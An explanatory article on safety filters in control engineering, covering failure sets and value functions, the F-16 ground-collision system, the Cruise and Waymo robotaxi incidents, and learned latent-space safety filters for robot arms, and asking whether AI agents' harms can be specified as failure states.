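# Can the harms of AI agents be written as a set of failure states?

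## What a safety filter guarantees

A safety filter, a mechanism from control engineering, checks each action a machine is about to take. It replaces the action if it would put the machine on course for a bad state, such as a collision, from a list written in advance. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, can do psychological, informational, social and delayed harm as well as physical harm. The question is whether people can list those harms as bad states too, and what the filter's guarantee leaves out even where they can.

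F-16 fighters have flown since autumn 2014 with a safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the system had by then saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

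Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and overrides a human pilot. The filter would work the same way if a neural network were flying, because it needs only the state of the aircraft and the proposed action. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter gets no harder to check as the controller grows more complicated, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. This is a large part of the appeal for AI, where the controller is usually too complex to verify directly.

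In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) survey the many designs in use and find the same three parts in all of them. A monitor tests the proposed action. The filter switches to a fallback policy when the action fails the test. An intervention rule determines how the fallback policy replaces or modifies the proposed action.

### States, failure sets and safe sets

If a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second, it needs 25 m to stop. That distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400/16.

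The state is the list of variables that a model uses to describe the world at one moment. For this car, the gap to the obstacle and the speed are enough. The failure set contains every state that the designer declares unacceptable in advance, which for the car means every state with a gap below zero. A margin function gives each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is in the failure set and otherwise measures how far the state is from failure. For the car, the gap can serve as the margin function.

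At 30 m the car is in the safe set, with 5 m to spare. The safe set contains the states from which some course of action keeps the system out of the failure set forever, under the model's assumptions. At 24 m and the same speed, the car is in the unsafe set, where no course of action is sure to keep it out of the failure set. The car is still intact at that point, and the obstacle is some way off. Hobbs and colleagues give the starker example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

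If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. At 30 m from the obstacle it is already in the unsafe set, because it will hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s even if it brakes at once. Its position and speed are the same as on the dry road. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what the machine can still do from there, as well as on how near the failure is.

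The guarantee has to hold for ever, but no computer can check an endless future step by step. Engineers therefore use invariance, the property that a system which starts in a given set never leaves it. They show that from every state in the set, at least one action leads to a next state that is also in the set. The same argument then applies at every later step. The simplest case is a car at rest in front of the obstacle, which stays there by doing nothing. Full braking, the car's fallback policy, brings it to rest in front of the obstacle from any state in the safe set. The F-16's fallback is a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull.

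### The value function and the switching rule

To find the safe set for a less simple machine, engineers compute a value function. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on, provided that it takes the best available actions. The equation defines V(s) recursively as the smaller of the current margin and the best value the system can secure from the next state.

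In the car example, full braking on the dry road shrinks the gap from 30 m to 14 m after one second and 6 m after two, and the car stops with 5 m left. Nothing changes after that, so V is 5 at rest. Working backwards, V is the smaller of 6 and 5 one step earlier, then the smaller of 14 and 5, and the smaller of 30 and 5 at the start, so it is 5 throughout. Softer braking would lower the result, so the maximum over actions picks full braking. For this car, V equals the gap minus the stopping distance. On the wet road that is 30 − 50 = −20. The size of this number has little physical meaning, since the car would have hit the obstacle long before covering 50 m, but its sign correctly marks the starting state as unsafe. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more, and all other states are unsafe.

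Using a number rather than a plain yes or no lets the system tell which of two actions leaves it better off, even while both are still safe. Hsu and colleagues trace this approach to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s who studied games of pursuit. Whether a pursuer catches an evader is a yes-or-no question. Isaacs recast it as a contest over the closest distance between them and showed that the best strategies for the contest are also the best for the original game.

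The filter computes the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is zero or more in that state, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

Suppose the driver proposes to hold 20 m/s and the filter runs ten times a second, so the car covers 2 m between checks. At 30 m from the obstacle, the proposal leads to 28 m, where V is 3, so the filter allows it. At 28 m, the proposal leads to 26 m, where V is 1, so the filter allows it again. At 26 m, the proposal would lead to 24 m, where V is −1, so the filter brakes and the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

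Nakamura and colleagues give a simpler version of the rule, which tests V at the current state. With checks a tenth of a second apart, this version would act too late for this car. At 26 m, V is still positive, so the car continues to 24 m before the next check, and full braking from there ends in a collision at 4 m/s. A designer who uses the simpler test has to set the threshold above zero.

So far the car's behaviour has been perfectly predictable. When it is not, the designer plans for the worst behaviour the model allows. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the value function is the smallest margin that the controller can maintain under the worst disturbance in the model. If the road may be wet or dry and the filter cannot tell which, it has to assume the wet-road deceleration of 4 m/s² and start braking at about 50 m every time, even on dry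 days. Wider bounds on the disturbance protect against more cases but make the filter intervene more often. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model in which the disturbance can put the system into any state. Such a model is consistent with every history anyone could record, but it is useless for a filter because no state is safe under it.

### The guarantee is a conditional

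A safety filter guarantees that the system never enters the failure set, provided it starts in the safe set, its dynamics and the disturbances stay within the modelled bounds, the filter measures the state well enough, and the machine carries out the fallback when the filter calls for it.

Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this. The filter passes an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so the fallback remains available at every later step, though the machine may never use it. The result holds for every possible controller, including an incompetent or hostile one, so it applies even to a system that contains a neural network nobody understands. But it depends on its premises, and each of them can fail for the car.

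If the filter is switched on at 24 m, the theorem does not apply. The filter will still brake, and an impact at 4 m/s is much better than one at 20 m/s, but no guarantee covers this. Hobbs and colleagues note that once a collision is inevitable, driving a system back towards its safe set is not necessarily the right response, and they point to separate work on minimising the damage. The car's V is measured in metres and does not account for injuries.

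The modelled bounds fail when the road is wet but the filter's model assumes dry-road braking. At 30 m from the obstacle, the filter computes a value of 5 when the true value is −20. It therefore doesn't brake until 26 m, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s, even though every step of the arithmetic was correct. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

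A small measurement error can make the filter fail. If the sensor overstates the gap by 2 m, the filter brakes at a true distance of 24 m instead of 26, and the car has 1 m too little room to stop. The standard remedy, which Hsu and colleagues build into their theorem, is to require that the fallback succeed from every state consistent with the measurements so far. This again makes the filter more cautious.

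The fallback fails if the brakes fail or if somebody overrides it. The designers of Auto GCAS deliberately allowed overrides. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce requirements that let the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off, and that forbid a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. The off switch weakens the formal guarantee, but it also helped win the pilots' trust, and the filter can't protect anyone if pilots refuse to fly with it.

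All four premises rely on the assumption that the filter has a correct value function, or a valid substitute for one. Exact computation on a grid is impractical beyond about six continuous variables, because the computation required grows exponentially with their number, so larger systems need approximations. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compared several on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for them to compute the true safe set as well. A filter with the true safe set avoided collisions in all 100 trials. Filters with three kinds of control barrier function, which engineers construct from the equations of motion as a substitute for the value function, avoided collisions in 68%, 86% and 73% of trials. Wang and colleagues attribute the 68% result partly to the function accounting only for the edge of the track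 and not for the limits on speed and turning. Filters that used neural networks avoided collisions in at least 99% of trials, although a trained network is unproven until somebody verifies it separately.

Some filters give a weaker guarantee by design, keeping the system out of the failure set with a probability of, say, 99%. Failures can then happen even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worrying for a self-driving car, where the rare events are often the fatal ones.

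### The failure set comes from a person

The failure set is an input, and none of the premises concerns what it contains. In Nakamura and colleagues' account, a domain expert first specifies the failure set, and V and the fallback are then computed from it. They also train a classifier to recognise failures in camera images, but its training labels still come from outside the equation. If the margin function is badly chosen, the equation still returns a value function, and the result is just as rigorous.

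The car's failure set contains only a collision with the obstacle in front. If a lorry is following 10 m behind, full braking may well cause a rear collision while V stays positive. The designer can add the lorry's distance and speed to the state and a rear collision to the failure set. The safe set then shrinks, and in heavy traffic it may shrink to nothing, since avoiding the obstacle and avoiding the lorry can require opposite actions. If the designer overlooks the lorry, nothing in the calculation will reveal the omission. Conditions that depend on the past also have to be added explicitly. For example, the failure set cannot include a limit on the driver's hours at the wheel until someone adds a running total of those hours to the state.

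Designers disagree about what belongs in the set of failure states, even for one type of machine. In the race-car study by Wang and colleagues, the car has to keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so a parked car counts as a failure, while parking is the safest thing the car in front of the obstacle can do.

Auto GCAS shows how much judgement goes into defining a failure set that looks obvious. The system exists to stop aircraft from hitting the ground, but they also have to touch the ground to land, so the requirements bar a recovery during landings. They also bar one during aerial refuelling. In order of precedence, the requirements are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Judgement also determined the timing. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From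 their ratings, the engineers concluded that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which determines whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which determines whether it meets its users' needs. The filter's theorem belongs only to verification. Hsu and colleagues say that a filter establishes the conditions under which a system will not suffer a "specified class of catastrophic failures", in reply to critics who think that engineers are promising absolute safety. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but someone else still has to specify the failures. Hobbs and colleagues concede that in practice designers can rarely put the whole state into one vector and all the constraints into one explicit set, even for aircraft and spacecraft, where the variables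 are physical quantities.

### Nothing bad, and something good

Computer scientists divide requirements into safety properties and liveness properties, and a safety filter handles only the first kind. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can make up for it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates the distinction in terms of evidence, noting that a finite beginning of a run can refute a safety property for good.

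A safety filter guarantees safety properties, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", but not liveness properties, such as "the car eventually reaches its destination". A car that has stood on the hard shoulder for ten hours has satisfied its filter, and it has not yet violated the liveness property, because it could still arrive. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) notes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. A good filter limits this problem by overriding only actions that would leave the safe set. This gives the controller as much freedom as safety permits, but does not guarantee that the controller will do anything useful with it.

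A requirement that something eventually happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. "The car arrives within an hour" is a safety property because a missed deadline cannot be undone. If the state variables include a clock, a designer can write lateness into the failure set. The filter then needs a fallback that reliably gets the car to its destination on time, whatever the traffic does within the modelled bounds, so full braking no longer works. The same applies to duties to act. No filter can enforce a requirement that an assistant pass on an urgent warning at some point. With a time limit, a filter can check the assistant's progress against the deadline, but it also needs a fallback that can deliver the warning.

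## A robotaxi that hit a pedestrian and then pulled over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Collision is about as clear a failure as a designer can specify, but a guarantee against it would not have covered what the taxi did after the impact.

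### The accident

The fullest account is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed in partly redacted form with California's utilities regulator. At 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking.

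The robotaxi had tracked both the Nissan and the woman, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. Its planning software checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. The robotaxi continued at about 18 mph. The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. When she then landed in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi was 6.55 m from the point where it would hit her.

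Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a braking command would have prevented the collision. The software sent the command about half a second later, and the robotaxi was still moving at 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her.

Exponent's own figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided the collision if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The robotaxi covered more than 20 m in the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, and it needed about 6.55 m to stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also concludes that it had time to stop. Exponent's summary nevertheless suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted.

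According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision and stay where it was after others, depending on what it had hit, where and how hard. The software located the impact using the positions it had tracked just beforehand. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the car's position as a place to stop.

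The robotaxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software registered the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Without that fault, Koopman notes, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

### What a guarantee against collision leaves out

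Suppose the robotaxi had a safety filter whose failure set was "contact with a person". Once the car hit someone, it would be outside the safe set, and the filter's guarantee would not cover anything it did afterwards. Under this definition of failure, the car's later actions could neither undo the violation nor make it worse.

Suppose the margin is −1 in every state where the car is touching a person, and the distance to the nearest person otherwise. Standing still and creeping forward with the woman under the car both lead to another state of contact, so the value function assigns −1 to each. A filter that picks the action with the highest value would rank them equally. If driving over her would end the contact by the next check, the filter would choose that, because the next state would have a positive value.

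The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian while carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over. Engineers call the goal of a fallback a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving out of the way because people had criticised its robotaxis for getting stranded and blocking traffic. Verifying a fallback shows that it keeps the machine out of the failure set, but the check doesn't cover harms that the set leaves out.

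Braking alone can also cause harm. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports on an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, into 7,632 occasions on which Cruise vehicles braked hard, including some when braking was justified. The agency found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user (somebody outside a vehicle) and caused injury. It also reviewed cases in which Cruise cars had become immobilised, none of which led to a crash or an injury. Immobilised cars therefore caused less harm than hard braking in those records, though the risk depends heavily on where the car stops.

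A single label also doesn't distinguish minor collisions from severe ones. In January 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). A failure set that contains only "contact with a person" puts this collision in the same category as the one that injured the woman in San Francisco. If a filter can no longer avoid contact, this specification doesn't rank a gentler collision above a harder one.

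### Causing an accident rather than being in one

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which cannot stop one of them from driving into it. If a designer plans for the worst that other drivers could do, the safe set on a busy road is empty.

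The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore changed the definition of failure. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to guarantee that a car never causes an accident. It turns the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

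d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at up to B.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the response time is one second, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 21 m before it starts braking. It is then doing 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 56.5 m. If the response time is half a second, the safe distance falls to about 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to be settled with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics*, a 2021 study of the model's logic, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social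 one, because it depends on what a society accepts.

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has to respond within ρ and brake at b or harder. If it does, and the front car cut in too close, the rear car is not to blame for a crash. Blame thus depends on which car made the distance unsafe and what each car did next. To put "caused an accident" into a failure set, a designer has to add that history to the state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that, under the model's assumptions, cars obeying it do not collide along the direction of travel.

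Under RSS, the robotaxi would probably not have been at fault for the first impact. It was travelling at 8.2 m/s when the woman landed. Even with a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of nearly 10 m to a stationary obstacle. She was closer than that, and the robotaxi had done nothing to cause it. The braking command came 0.53 seconds after she landed, which complies with RSS if regulators set the response time at 0.6 seconds but is slightly too late if they set it at 0.5.

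The seconds before that are harder to judge, because RSS also requires a car to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Koopman notes that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. A court would have to decide whether a careful driver should have foreseen that the Nissan would throw her sideways, since a formula for following distance can't settle that question.

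RSS gives a different result for the dragging. When a person is touching the front of the car, no forward speed keeps a safe distance, so the natural reading of RSS is that the car must stay where it is. On that reading, the robotaxi caused her injuries from the dragging, regardless of who caused the earlier ones. RSS handles this better than a bare collision set because its duties continue after an impact. But its planning rules use positions from the sensing system, and the robotaxi's software had placed her at the side of the car rather than the front.

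Defining failure by cause also makes it easy to stop investigating once somebody else is at fault. According to the law firm's report that accompanied Exponent's analysis, Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the accident. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

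### Passing a stopped school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November but no collisions, so a filter that guarded only against collisions would have recorded no failures.

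The cause was a conflict between staying stopped for a school bus and not holding it up. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what others would do, the software in some cars classified them as blocking the bus they had stopped for, and they moved off. Waymo's fix, installed by 17 November, gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

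A designer can easily write this failure as a set of states defined by the car's position and speed, the bus's position, and whether the bus's signals are on. The signals' status proved hard to measure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January, after the recall. The robotaxi stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

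In November 2026 the vehicle safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are involved and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

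### Adding states and grading the margin

An engineer can reply that the case shows a poor specification rather than a limit of the method. The designer can add a variable that records whether the car has hit something, and a second failure set that covers moving while a person may be in contact with the car. Standing still is then a fallback that works from any stopped state. Cruise made a similar change to its collision software, and says that with the update the car would have remained stopped on 2 October. If standing still can cause a rear-end crash, the designer can add that crash to the failure set too.

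Representing severity requires a graded margin. Suppose the first impact scores −3 and the dragging −2. The value function keeps only the lowest margin, so before the impact it assigns the run −3 whether or not the car drags the pedestrian. A running total of harm fixes this, because it reaches −5 with the dragging and −3 without it. The designer can then treat each level of harm as a separate failure set and have the filter limit harm to the lowest level still achievable. Somebody has to decide how the injuries compare, but that doesn't justify scoring them all the same.

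The reply is right that, in principle, a designer could have written down everything that went wrong in San Francisco, since it all involved positions, speeds and contact. Cruise had already partly done this. Its software ranked collisions by the likelihood of injury and chose a response to match, but it ranked this one wrongly because it had located the woman incorrectly. A variable for "person under the car" would have needed sensor data, and the lidar did not cover that area. A side camera did show her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person.

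The usual remedy for uncertain measurements is a more cautious filter, which here would keep the car still after an unclear impact until somebody had looked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. That seems right, since remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening. The stopped car would have blocked a lane. This remedy also relies on the judgment of the person who looks, and in Austin the car waited for a person's answer, which was wrong.

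The designer also has to anticipate the case. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". After the accident, Cruise searched its driving records, ran simulations, and estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, while its cars had driven just over five million.

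## A robot arm that learns from images what counts as a spill

Unlike the robotaxi's failures in San Francisco, a spill is hard to describe in terms of positions, speeds and contact. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, the outcome depends on how the soft bag folds and where the sweets lie inside it, which the cameras can't show. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets are on the table. Nakamura and colleagues therefore label images instead of writing a formula, and a neural network learns the failure set from the labels.

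### From labelled images to a filter

The method starts with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings of a robot to predict the results of its actions. One part, the encoder, compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. This list replaces the gap and speed from the braking car example, but nobody decides what each number stands for. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action.

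The margin function comes from a classifier, a smaller network that gives each latent state a score. Safe images should score above zero and failed ones below. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss. For a safe image, the loss is the amount by which the score falls short of a small positive number, δ. For a failed image, it is the amount by which the score exceeds −δ. If δ is 0.1, a score of 0.04 gives a loss of 0.06 on a safe image and 0.14 on a failed one, while a score of 0.5 on a safe image gives a loss of zero. The researchers average the loss separately over the safe images and the failed images, then add the two averages, so a few failures count as much as many successes. Without δ, the classifier could reach a loss of zero by scoring every image zero.

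This loss trains the classifier only to separate images that show a failure from those that don't. An image that scores 0.5 is therefore not necessarily farther from failure than one that scores 0.2, whereas the braking car's margin was a distance in metres.

The value function keeps the same form as before, with the classifier's score as the margin and the world model's prediction as the next state. It can't be computed exactly, because the latent state contains 544 numbers for a simulated car and nearly 100,000 for the real arm. Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning, which finds good actions by trial and error. The trials run inside the world model's predictions, which the researchers call its imagination, so this stage requires no more real spills. The filter uses the same switching rule as before, but for the real arm the researchers set the threshold at 0.3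 instead of zero to leave room for error.

### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

The researchers used a simulated car to check the latent filter against a known answer. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s near a round obstacle and can only go straight or turn left or right. Its true state has three variables, few enough for the researchers to compute the exact safe set on a grid. The latent filter learned from images and the car's heading in 2,000 runs of random driving. Its F1 score was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that learned in the same way from the car's true state. This score combines the share of states marked safe that are safe with the share of safe states that the filter finds. The latent filter wrongly marked 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The researchers also started the car from 250 states from which the exact solution can keep it safe. The latent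 filter's fallback policy avoided the obstacle in 240 cases, compared with 246 for the filter that learned from the true state. Because failure has a simple formula here, the experiment tests the method but doesn't show whether images can replace formulas.

In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither toppled, so banning contact would have been the wrong specification. Over 50 runs, a controller without a filter toppled a block 36% of the time. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. A rival filter, which estimates the risk of failure, reached 22% only at a setting that left 70% of the runs unfinished. In one recording, the classifier placed only the last image in the failure set, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function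 was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, so that state was already in the unsafe set.

The third experiment used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one, and labelled the failures by hand. To get a controller that would spill often, they trained one on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. On an unsealed bag, this controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reported 63.6% fall in failures. In three of those four spills, only one sweet fell out. A competent controller dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. Fifteen runs is a small sample, and the weak controller was deliberately trained to spill, but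 the same filter also stopped a human operator from yanking the bag upwards.

### What remains of the guarantee

Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly solved latent filter would offer an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot would do all it could to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They claim no formal assurance for the filter they built, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong, and how their errors combine is still an open problem.

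The filter also protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data had to include spills. The filter still worked with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent a spill with two kinds of M&Ms, which come in stiffer bags. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags well enough but the world model predicted their motion wrongly.

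Sometimes the latent state lacks the information needed to detect a failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With colour and infrared cameras, the filter lifted it in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of trials. The researchers then trained another world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The new filter lifted the pan every time without an infrared camera, but at more variable temperatures and often earlier than necessary. It had learned to respond to overheating but still could not determine the wax's temperature.

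In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues compared a filter that had only a camera with one that also had a touch sensor. They used 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. In the test, each filter let a full bottle pour in 14% of runs. Pouring is harmless when the bottle is empty, and the filter with the touch sensor allowed it in 60% of those runs. The camera-only filter allowed it in 18%, so it barely distinguished empty bottles from full ones.

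*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves why this has to happen. A latent filter's decision depends only on the latent state and the proposed action. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, the filter makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one. To catch every danger, it must also refuse actions in safe situations that share a latent state with dangerous ones. A second encoder, trained only on safety labels, can recover information the first one discarded, but not information the camera never recorded. In the paper's navigation task, this encoder led to the fewest needless refusals.

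The predictions can also be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on driving data in which the car never entered one of the forbidden regions. When they simulated a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to somewhere safe. To address this, they train several predictors and add to the failure set every transition for which their predictions differ too much. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

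This method can cover some hazards that nobody has labelled, but only if the predictors disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. This is the learned-model version of the wet road in the braking example. The predictors agreed but were wrong, and the filter of Seo and colleagues failed to prevent a crash. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of latent states it considers. It then acts on the worst value in that range, and in the simulation it steered the car clear. This correction relies on past errors, so they have to show up while there is still time to act.

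### Constraints given as a picture or a sentence

A filter trained on spills has to be retrained for any other failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome. Its filter compares the current latent state with that of the picture and treats the current state as a failure if their similarity passes a threshold set using labelled pairs of images. On the simulated car, the filter reached an F1 score of 0.971 across 50 different pictures, compared with 0.980 for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle.

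Another test used a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, with a picture of chocolates in the forbidden area to define what to avoid. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. When the picture showed an area between those that three fixed filters had learned, the new filter detected the danger but the fixed filters did not.

A picture of a failure doesn't specify which of its features is the failure. Agrawal and colleagues chose the relevant feature in advance by training the similarity measure on the positions of objects, because similarity in the raw latent state worked poorly. We therefore can't expect their filter to forbid crushed chocolates, for instance. The filter also accepts only the kind of pictures the world model saw in training.

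A sentence can name the feature directly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter trained on instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" and tested on simulated arms. When the arm had to move a block past such obstacles, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better with instructions about which coloured block to grasp next. With three blocks, it kept to the right order in 80% of runs, while the unfiltered controller never did.

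To test whether the filter responded to the sentence or avoided every object, the researchers put one forbidden and one permitted object in each scene. The arm touched the permitted object in 74% of the runs where the controller headed for it, and the forbidden object in 26% of the runs where the controller headed for that one. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the sentence made little difference.

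The failure set in these experiments was still a formula. The user's sentence determined the obstacle, but in training the simulator computed the margin as a distance. Tabbara and colleagues had considered asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether a scene violated the sentence. They tested eleven such models on 250 failures and 250 harmless scenes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate overall, detected 56.4% of the failures. Only one model detected more, and it raised false alarms on nearly two thirds of the harmless scenes.

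### Peanuts, blueberries and the long list

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, doubt that this approach can cover everything a household robot might do. The five researchers include Andrea Bajcsy, who also worked on the Skittles filter. They define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of physical states, which is the same as the failure set. They define semantic safety as depending on what things mean and how they relate. Their examples of semantically unsafe actions are serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater.

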